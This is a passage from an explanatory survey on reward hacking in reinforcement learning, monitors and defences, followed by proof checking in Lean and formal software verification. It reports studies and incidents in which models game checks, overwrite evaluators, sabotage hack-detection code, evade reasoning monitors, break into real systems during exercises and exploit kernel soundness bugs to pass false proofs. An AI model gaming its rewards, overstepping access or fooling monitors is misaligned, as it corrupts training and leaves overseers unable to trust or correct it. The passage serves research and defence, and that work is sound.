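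Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since the eight models trained without it (as far as outsiders can tell) produced none. This comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 nano accounts for almost three-quarters of all the shortcuts, and two of the three OLMo models produced none despite being trained with RLVR. Comparing the two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models is more informative. OLMo-3.1 had more of the same kind of training as OLMo-3, and only OLMo-3.1 took shortcuts.

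The researchers also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one by the original check and the other by the renamed check. For the first 250 steps, the copy rewarded by the original check scored about equally on both. Its score on the original check then kept rising while its score on the renamed check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy rewarded by the renamed check never developed a gap, which is direct evidence that rewarding the original check caused it. The experiment had one run of each kind, on one type of puzzle.

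GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list in the form of a rule that included the names of particular cars. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule, so the model put its list in that form. The check that uses renaming cannot distinguish between these explanations. An answer that described each eastbound train by its full set of features, without naming it, would also pass this check and still miss the pattern.

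### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Learning to cheat on coding tests becomes a safety problem if it changes how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a pretrained model, gave it knowledge of possible hacks through specially written documents or a prompt, and trained it on coding environments the researchers knew were exploitable, taken from Anthropic's real training runs.

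The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about harmful goals, though the training had rewarded neither. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

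The researchers supplied the knowledge of hacks and picked the vulnerable environments, so the experiment shows that the effect can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. For comparison, the models in Anthropic's own incidents during security exercises pursued the assigned task recklessly, and Mythos 5 kept interpreting clear evidence of the real internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic investigated this biased reasoning and found no single cause. It appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Hu and colleagues are more inclined to see a connection with reward hacking, and list autonomous cyberattacks among the behaviours that research suggests it could generalise to.

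### Reward-seeking

One possible explanation for such spreading is that the model learns something more general than a set of tricks, namely to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Meinke complains that people often confuse it with reward hacking, and gives an example of each combination:

| | Does not reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
|---|---|---|
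| Behaves as intended | Solves a coding task without considering how anyone will score it | Could cheat on the tests, but refrains because a grader would probably catch it |
| Hacks the reward | A simulated boat spins in circles because that scores highly | Cheats on the tests after concluding that it will pay |

The model in the top right cell is the difficult one to identify. It gives the same output as the model to its left as long as it expects a competent grader, so no test of outputs alone will distinguish the two.

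Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, get around this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of the model on different invented documents. In one experiment, the first copy's documents say that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second copy's documents say the reverse. Both copies then face a task they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The more their behaviour differs in line with what each believes the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is. They use documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one of their examples.

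They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version had already broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before this fine-tuning, so the larger effect came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. That belief made the model mostly honest, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

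A second set of tests used harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided increasingly with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so it is unlikely that the model had just become more suggestible. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack its rewards raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

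The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The study was a course project on a single model family, but its result is consistent with the train puzzles, where Olmo 3 took shortcuts only after its developers trained it for longer.

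*Physics of RL* offers a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a mathematical account of the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The account is meant to let researchers measure these pressures and so test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. Some rough arithmetic shows why variety could matter. If 10,000 training attempts are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them has up to 1,000 chances of being rewarded, but with 1,000 environments it has only ten. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts either way. Li and colleagues' tiny multiplication model showed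 something similar when one wrong number worked on every question.

If this is right, the standard remedy for a bad proxy could backfire. Developers usually add training situations in which the proxy and the real goal favour different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker will predict what the grader will reward there too, so training has nothing to penalise. Training against a particular misbehaviour might only teach the model what graders reward in that setting.

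### Testing the verifier before training

Developers can look for flaws in a verifier before a policy exploits them. One method is fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs to see where it goes wrong. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to three kinds of verifier: answer checkers for mathematics, validators for tool calls (structured requests to another program), and test suites for code. Ray wrote a flawed and a strict version of each, gave both the same generated outputs, and recorded every output that only the flawed version accepted.

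The flawed versions accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none, as expected, since Ray had written them to fix those flaws. The step-by-step repairs are more useful because they show which fixes matter. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the mathematics rate from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers had no further effect, and a tighter numerical tolerance then cut the rate to zero. For code, requiring a returned value instead of printed text cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

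A policy would find such flaws quickly. A simple search that picked at random from a fixed set of response templates found an exploit in the mathematics checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. When Ray optimised the templates against that checker, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict version of the checker accepted only 15% of the answers.

A strict verifier can reject correct answers, and Ray warns that a verifier may need to accept several valid formats. In a test of existing software, though, the stricter checker did better. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong, all of which mentioned the right value without presenting it as a final answer. The stricter checker accepted none of the 60, and both accepted all 40 correct answers. With a more varied set of correct answers, the stricter checker might have rejected some.

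Hidden tests and the renamed train puzzles both add a check that an honest solution passes and a shortcut fails. Developers can use this check as the reward, which removes the incentive for that shortcut. They can instead keep it out of training and treat a gap between its score and the original verifier's score as a warning, but this stops working once the policy trains on the extra check as well.

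### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Some policies raise their reward by altering the program that scores them. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite its evaluator. By the end it was hacking in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. In a similar study, hacking took hold in only two of eight cases trained with reinforcement learning alone, so a policy that can alter its evaluator won't necessarily do so.

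Running the evaluator and storing the correct answers where the policy can't reach them prevents this whole class of exploits, which adding more tests can't do. It doesn't fix flaws in the check itself. Neither the lists of trains nor the blank responses that fooled judges required special access.

Isolation also has to work in practice. The exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

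### Catching cheating during training

Reading a sample of rewarded outputs is the most direct defence. If a share $h$ of them are hacks, the chance of seeing at least one among $n$ randomly chosen outputs is

$$1-(1-h)^n.$$

If 1% of outputs are hacks, reading 300 randomly chosen outputs gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the reader can recognise a hack on sight. When the task is to find a general rule about trains, a tired reader might miss an answer that only lists individual trains in the form of a rule.

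Automated monitors can read far more transcripts than people can. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated.

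When a monitor is part of the reward, training penalises the hacks it flags, but the hacks it misses still earn full reward, so the policy can drift towards those. The monitor then flags fewer and fewer hacks, even though the policy cheats as much as before.

Hu and colleagues propose a way around this, a method called GRAFT that leaves the reward unchanged. When the monitor flags an attempt, training may change only a small set of extra parameters, which the developers delete at the end. In their experiments, deleting these parameters reduced or stopped the cheating, including kinds the monitor could not detect, and the model kept its improvement at the real task. This is probably because the extra parameters, once they produce the flagged hacks, also produce similar unflagged ones, so the rest of the model has less to learn from them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors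 in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports that the models had between 135 million and 8 billion parameters and that the monitors were simple. A related test, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on transcripts from stronger models that cheated, gave similar results.

### Changing the instructions

Clearer instructions help with ambiguous tasks by stating requirements that were left out. Instructions can also permit the cheating, a technique called inoculation prompting. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that exploiting the check was acceptable. The model still cheated almost all the time, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so training does not also reinforce defying them.

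Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what models learn from hacks without preventing them, so it is a fallback for flaws that developers failed to find. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy and cite later work in which models trained this way still generalised badly. MacDiarmid and colleagues found two other measures effective: preventing the hacks and making safety training more varied. Anthropic has since reported that adding alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. It has also renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that reward misbehaviour, but warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

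## What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker confirms every step of an argument, so it needs no answer key, and a single accepted proof can cover infinitely many cases. This makes it the strictest verifier in common use and the hardest for a policy to exploit, but in 2026 people and AI systems found several ways to get checkers to accept false results. A more common problem is that a formal statement doesn't match what its author meant, which a checker can't detect.

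### A small proof in Lean

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, who fill in small gaps as they read. A formal proof states every step in a language with exact rules, so a program can check it mechanically. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) attributes Lean's appeal to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

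Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

`P` and `Q` stand for any two propositions, and `h` is the hypothesis that both are true. The conclusion, `Q ∧ P`, states the same thing with the order swapped. The proof, which comes after `:=`, pairs the second half of `h` with the first. Writing `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead would put a proof of `P` where a proof of `Q` is required, and Lean would reject the proof.

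Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as a programming language treats 7 as an object of the type "integer". To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the object and compares it with the statement.

### From source text to the kernel

The line above leaves a good deal unsaid, such as which propositions the pair is about. A part of Lean called the elaborator fills this in and produces something like:

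```
fun (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) =>
  @And.intro Q P (@And.right P Q h) (@And.left P Q h)
```

Longer proofs use tactics, which are small programs that build pieces of a proof, so one word in the source can stand for a page of algebra. The elaborator runs the tactics and passes the explicit proof to the kernel, the only part of Lean that can accept or reject it. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel contains little more than the operations for inferring types, comparing expressions and checking definitions, and Lean's designers kept it small to make the system more trustworthy.

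With this design, nobody has to trust the tactics, or the person or AI model that wrote the proof, because the kernel should reject any faulty proof they produce. Users still have to trust the kernel program, the compiler that builds it, the computer that runs it, and the logic it implements. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) starts from the known result that this logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory, with an added assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. It then shows that the two systems prove the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, a large part of mathematics.

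Some features require users to trust more software. A tactic called `native_decide` settles a calculation by running compiled code, so proofs that use it also depend on Lean's whole compiler, and compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements. What a user sees on the screen depends on still more software. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical short proof of that theorem. The trick relied on a bug in how Lean handles pieces of text, not on a fault in the kernel. Ilunga's team at the security company Trail of Bits found the bug while reviewing code with GPT-5.6.

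### What acceptance means

When the kernel accepts a proof, it establishes that a particular formal statement $S$ follows from particular axioms $A$, which logicians write as

$$A \vdash S.$$

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) explains that a finished proof should depend on at most three standard ones. Under these axioms, roughly, equivalent propositions are equal, one can treat equivalent objects as the same, and one can choose an element from any non-empty collection. The list also exposes unfinished proofs, because Lean records the placeholder `sorry` as an extra axiom.

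Assumptions can also appear in the statement itself, where the axiom list won't show them. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) includes a partial Lean version of its geometry proof that takes up to 17 results from the literature as hypotheses. The kernel certifies that the theorem holds if those results do. This is a useful check on the new part of the argument, and the paper states the check's limits.

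A rejection establishes much less than an acceptance. The kernel rejects a proof with even one missing step, though the statement may be true and the idea of the proof sound. This makes the checker's verdict an unusually strict training reward. It should almost never reward a proof that doesn't establish the formal statement (a false positive), but it often fails to reward a model that had a correct argument (a false negative).

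Mickus and Petkevičius point out that once the kernel accepts a complete proof, nobody needs to review the intermediate lemmas, since even a strange lemma cannot make a faithful final statement false. A person has to read only that statement and the definitions it uses.

### When the statement says something else

The specification gap is the difference between what a formal statement says and what its author meant. In Lean, it often comes from conventions that differ from ordinary mathematics. For example, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another in Lean must give a natural number, so $2 - 3$ is defined as 0.

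Suppose someone wants to state that subtracting $b$ from $a$ and adding it back gives $a$, and declares both as natural numbers:

$$(a - b) + b = a.$$

The identity $(a - b) + b = a$ is false for Lean's natural numbers, because Lean returns 0 when subtraction would give a negative result. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the left side is $0 + 3 = 3$. The same convention can make a false claim provable. In ordinary arithmetic, $x - 3 = 0$ has exactly one solution, but among Lean's natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 all satisfy it. Division by zero causes the same problem, because Lean defines the result as 0.

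The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about formal mathematics, gives a more famous example. A natural attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem says that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because it doesn't require $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be positive, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Someone would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement.

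Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. In a worked example by Mickus and Petkevičius, the intended theorem is that $\sqrt{ab} \le (a+b)/2$ for all non-negative $a$ and $b$. If the statement instead requires both numbers to be at least 1, the kernel still accepts a proof of it, but that proof doesn't cover cases where either number is less than 1.

Contradictory hypotheses are the extreme case. If a theorem begins "let $n$ be a number less than 5 and greater than 7", its conclusion can be anything, because no number meets both conditions and so none can be a counterexample. Real errors are harder to see. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench, about repeating sequences, assumed that no number smaller than $N$ was a period of the sequence. Under the problem's definition of a period, however, Lean could easily prove that a smaller number was one (presumably zero, since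 shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged). The hypotheses could never all hold, so a prover could derive the conclusion without doing any of the intended mathematics.

Research problems have the same weakness. An AI system called Aristotle proved a weaker version of Erdős problem 124, an open problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

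Even an expert can't check some formal statements just by reading them, because they depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The Xena Project blog reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Lean's main library. The company Axiom has proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines. The blog reports that its writer has met nobody who claims to have checked all of them carefully, and it describes the existence of the proof as by far the best evidence that they are right. The proof is reasonable evidence against one kind of error, because if someone had defined one of the listed groups wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem unprovable. But it gives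 no protection against an error that makes the theorem weaker.

### An audit of five benchmarks

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such faults in five benchmarks for AI provers. Each problem pairs an English description with a formal statement in Lean, and a model solves it by producing a proof that Lean accepts. The researchers wrote programs to flag risky patterns, such as a subtraction of natural numbers with no guarantee that the first is at least as large as the second. They ran these on 13 released versions of the benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all.

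The programs reported 4,833 findings, most of them warnings rather than confirmed errors. About 1,500 concern a possible division by zero and about 800 a subtraction that may be cut off at zero, and some of these are harmless. When a language model reviewed the warnings for one benchmark, it dismissed about a third of the findings without dismissing any confirmed errors.

For 398 findings, the programs also produced mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample to the statement or a demonstration that its hypotheses contradict each other. Neither total is an error rate, because the 13 versions overlap and one problem can trigger several findings. One benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398, nearly all because its files used an axiom or a placeholder where a proof should be. If an axiom already asserts the answer, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing it.

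Faults like these can raise or lower a model's score. The researchers chose 20 problems with certified faults and corrected them by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. On ProofNet, where many statements were weaker than the English originals, repairs lowered the provers' pass rates. The two effects can partly cancel, so a benchmark's overall score may look plausible even if many of its problems are faulty. The test on 20 problems is too small to show how much a typical score would change.

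In training, an unprovable statement gives every attempt a reward of zero, so under GRPO the policy learns nothing from it and the computing time is wasted. If a statement's hypotheses contradict each other, however, the policy is rewarded for finding the contradiction and could learn to do the same on any other problem with that fault.

The same study describes a fault in Lean that affected a trained prover's results. Before version 4.20.0, a command that suggests proof steps could report success even though no finished theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this fault, one on the benchmark miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Three proofs are too few to establish Ammanamanchi and colleagues' conclusion that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. They also don't show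 whether the model learned to exploit the fault in training or came across it by chance. They do show that an evaluation has to confirm that the kernel accepted the theorem, rather than rely on the absence of an error message.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug can make every statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. People rarely found soundness bugs until 2026, when AI systems became good at finding them. Searches with Claude turned up seven in Rocq, another long-established proof assistant. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker needed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to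 cheat.

Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found an exception. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

The disproof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Lean's elaborator would have rejected the faulty definition, but the disproof used a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

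Lean's developers then searched for more bugs with the help of an OpenAI cybersecurity model. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list five soundness fixes and several precautionary changes. According to de Moura, the Collatz bug and the ones found with OpenAI's help were all programming mistakes reachable only through metaprogramming, meaning code that manipulates Lean itself. An ordinary proof in Lean's normal language could not trigger them by accident, so they give little reason to doubt mathematics already formalised. They are more worrying when Lean's verdict is the reward for training a model, because the model can write metaprograms too.

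Some people responded by proposing that Lean restrict metaprogramming. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could bypass the elaborator in other ways, for example by writing Lean's compiled files directly. On this view the kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

### Independent kernels and comparator

Because Lean stores the full proof, a second program can recheck it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) lists three ways to protect a proof assistant from its own bugs: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification of the checker. It argues that testing is the least effective of the three against soundness bugs, which tend to be where the developers never thought to look.

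Kumar's proof was a hard case for reimplementation because it also passed a roughly week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but that version had a separate flaw, which its developers had only just fixed, and the proof exploited the flaws in both kernels. The concern with language model judges was that they make the same mistakes on the same inputs, but kernels with entirely different mistakes can still fail together if someone builds a proof that exploits a flaw in each.

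Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that rechecking is worthwhile. He writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that the original kernel had accepted. In older systems such as Isabelle, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the basic rules of inference can create, so the system doesn't have to store proofs. Paulson argues that systems which do store them end up with too much in the kernel, where the Collatz bug was.

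De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, partly answers this. Nanoda caught all the further kernel bugs that OpenAI's model helped find. These were test cases, not false theorems that someone had believed, so Paulson's point about the historical record stands. But a second kernel such as Nanoda would have stopped an attacker who knew only those bugs. The postmortem also shows that the second kernel has to be truly independent, because Lean4Lean had copied this part of the official kernel's design, including the bug.

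A second kernel doesn't help if the submission tampers with the theorem or with the checking software. Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator as the "gold standard" for these cases. Someone trustworthy first writes a file containing the statement to prove. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and exports the result as plain data that can't run code. It then checks that the submission proves the same statement and uses only permitted axioms, and passes the proof to a kernel in a clean process. Most of the soundness bugs fixed in August could not get through this procedure, but two, including the Collatz bug, could unless the user also ran an external kernel.

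In October, Lean gained a command that rechecks a project with several kernels. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) lists four that Lean now includes besides the official one, among them nanoda and Lean4Lean. Another, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but readers must still trust that set theory is consistent and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof correctly. To guard against compiler bugs, the developers also translated con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

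Con-leche takes about 100 seconds to check Lean's main library of 2.5 million lines. Some AI-written projects are far larger, including one with more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running external kernels won't scale to that size.

### A bet on the next false proof

Two specialists in formal methods have publicly bet $256 on whether a flawed AI proof will fool experts within a year. To count, an AI-generated Lean proof must be published and pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it. It must then take at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof exploits a bug or proves a subtly wrong statement.

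Both expect AI systems to find and exploit more bugs in Lean. The one betting on a flawed proof argues that companies have strong reasons to train models on theorem proving, that such training reliably produces cheating, and that a model able to defeat both Lean and the company's monitors could probably fool people too. The other, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, thinks exploits break easily. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz proof produces an error when someone writes it out as ordinary source code and feeds it back to Lean. Code that interferes with Lean's internals also tends to look suspicious, and experts can use comparator's exported file to inspect a proof without running anything the attacker wrote.

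These are good arguments about kernel bugs, but the person making them admits to having thought less about misleading statements, which seem the more likely way for the bet to succeed. Comparator assumes the statement is the intended one, and extra kernels would all accept the same misleading statement. When a theorem has thousands of lines of definitions, someone could easily spend two days reading them and miss one wrong condition.

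### Machine-checked mathematics by AI

AI systems now produce formal proofs on a scale that no group of people could match. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean proof, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* puts the total computing cost at about $2,000. In September an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Xena Project blog's *FLT* (2026) notes that this was the last theorem outstanding on a well-known list of 100 challenges for proof assistants. The proof is 13 million lines long. The blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

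On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument of one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did. A kernel would have caught the mistake, because a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the one before. The three withdrawals are little evidence of how many other errors remain in the unchecked papers.

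Lean code establishes a paper's main theorem only when the formal statement matches the one in the paper and the proof passes the checks. The Xena Project blog recommends checking whether the statements match, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses and whether a second kernel accepts the proof. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers settles a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. By mid-November nobody had systematically run all four checks on the remaining theorems, although the blog's author had no reason to expect failures.

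*The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applies the same questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. Running more kernels could not have revealed this.

A Lean proof can establish the same theorem as a paper by a different argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's result that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. An AI system translating a written proof into Lean succeeds when the kernel accepts its output, and it may change the argument to achieve this. If the formal statement is right, the mismatch isn't evidence against the theorem, but mathematicians who read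 the paper for its method can't assume that Lean has checked the argument they are reading.

A count of accepted theorems can mislead in a similar way. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a public campaign to find faster methods for multiplying whole numbers. The campaign's website marked 88% of the entries as proved. It marked five of the ten larger goals as proved, but only three of those proofs established the full claim. In a separate session on one of the open goals, a DeepSeek model produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, none of which made progress toward the goal.

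Developers can ask a language model whether a formal statement matches its source, but this brings back the weaknesses of model judges. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol approved no weakened statements, but it recognised only 52.4% of the results that had actually been formalised. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, accept that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems and support a large effort to formalise mathematics, but they warn that a rushed effort would more likely than not do lasting damage.

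## Formal verification of software and the specification problem

Formally verifying software means proving that a program meets a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and having a machine check the proof. Experts used to spend years on such proofs. AI systems can now write many of them for about a dollar each, so getting the specification right is often the harder problem.

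### Preconditions and postconditions

A specification usually has two parts. The precondition is what the program may assume about its input, and the postcondition is what must be true of its output. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list isn't empty. The postcondition must require both that the result is at least as large as every number in the list and that it is in the list. Without the second requirement, a program that returned a billion for a list of small numbers would meet the specification.

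If $P(x)$ is the precondition on an input $x$ and $Q(x, y)$ is the postcondition relating $x$ to an output $y$, a program $f$ is correct when

$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow \big(f \text{ terminates on } x \text{ and } Q(x, f(x))\big).$$

A test checks $Q$ for one chosen $x$, but a proof has to cover every $x$, including lists of any length, so it needs a general argument about the program's loop. The usual tool is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. If the program tracks the maximum in a variable called `best`, the invariant is that `best` is the largest number read so far. This holds after the first number, and each pass preserves it because the program replaces `best` whenever it meets a larger number. When the program has read the whole list, the invariant implies the postcondition.

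Verification tools differ in how much of the proof they automate. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, turn the program into many small logical conditions and pass them to an automatic solver, so the author mostly supplies invariants and hints. Lean needs an explicit proof, though tactics can generate much of it.

Testing still has two advantages over proof. It runs the actual program on a real machine, whereas a proof is about a mathematical model of the program. It also requires only examples of correct behaviour, which are easier to give than a general definition.

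### What full verification used to cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system microkernel (the small core that controls access to memory and the processor). *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the proof, which took about 200,000 lines to verify about 8,700 lines of C. The work took roughly 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Proving that the C code matched its design exposed 160 bugs, and testing, early use and static analysis had caught only 16 of them. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct. Later work extended it to the compiled machine code on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

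CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program prescribes. Xavier Leroy estimated the effort at about three person-years in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009). Two years later, Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers on randomly generated programs in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. All the other compilers sometimes produced wrong code. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found wrong-code bugs only in parts that the proof didn't cover.

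Compilers are a favourable case for formal verification because, unlike most programs, they have a short, clear specification: the output must mean the same as the input.

### Vericoding and the falling cost of proof

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, published in September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean having a language model write a program and its proof from a formal specification. They released 12,504 specifications and tested nine models on the tasks that passed their quality checks, allowing a few attempts at each. At least one model succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. The best single model in each language solved 17.9%, 30.9% and 67.5% respectively. They attribute the low Lean figure mainly to models having trained more on mathematical proofs than on proofs about code. They also note that a person writing Lean sees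 the state of the proof constantly, while their models saw it only five times per task.

More feedback made a large difference. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks. In nearly the original set-up, without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, little more than its predecessor GPT-5's 22.5%. When it could reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's library, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty. The choice of model also mattered, since the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached only 57.0% with the same help.

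By late 2026, AI systems could solve nearly all the tasks in the older benchmarks. On DafnyBench, where a model restores missing proof hints, the best result rose from 68% in 2024 to 92.7% with *AxDafny* (2026). *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a DeepSeek model with public weights and no special training. The system proved 188 of the 189 tasks in VERINA and all 77 in AlgoVeri, where it also had to write the programs. The average cost at list prices was under ten cents a task. The remaining VERINA statement lacked a necessary precondition, and the system proved that it was false.

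The benchmark *VeriContest* (May 2026) consists of competitive-programming problems in Rust and scores specification, code and proof separately. At its release, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program on the first attempt for 92.18% of the problems and an acceptable specification for 48.31%. Given both, it wrote a valid Verus proof for only 13.95%. It completed all three stages for 5.29%.

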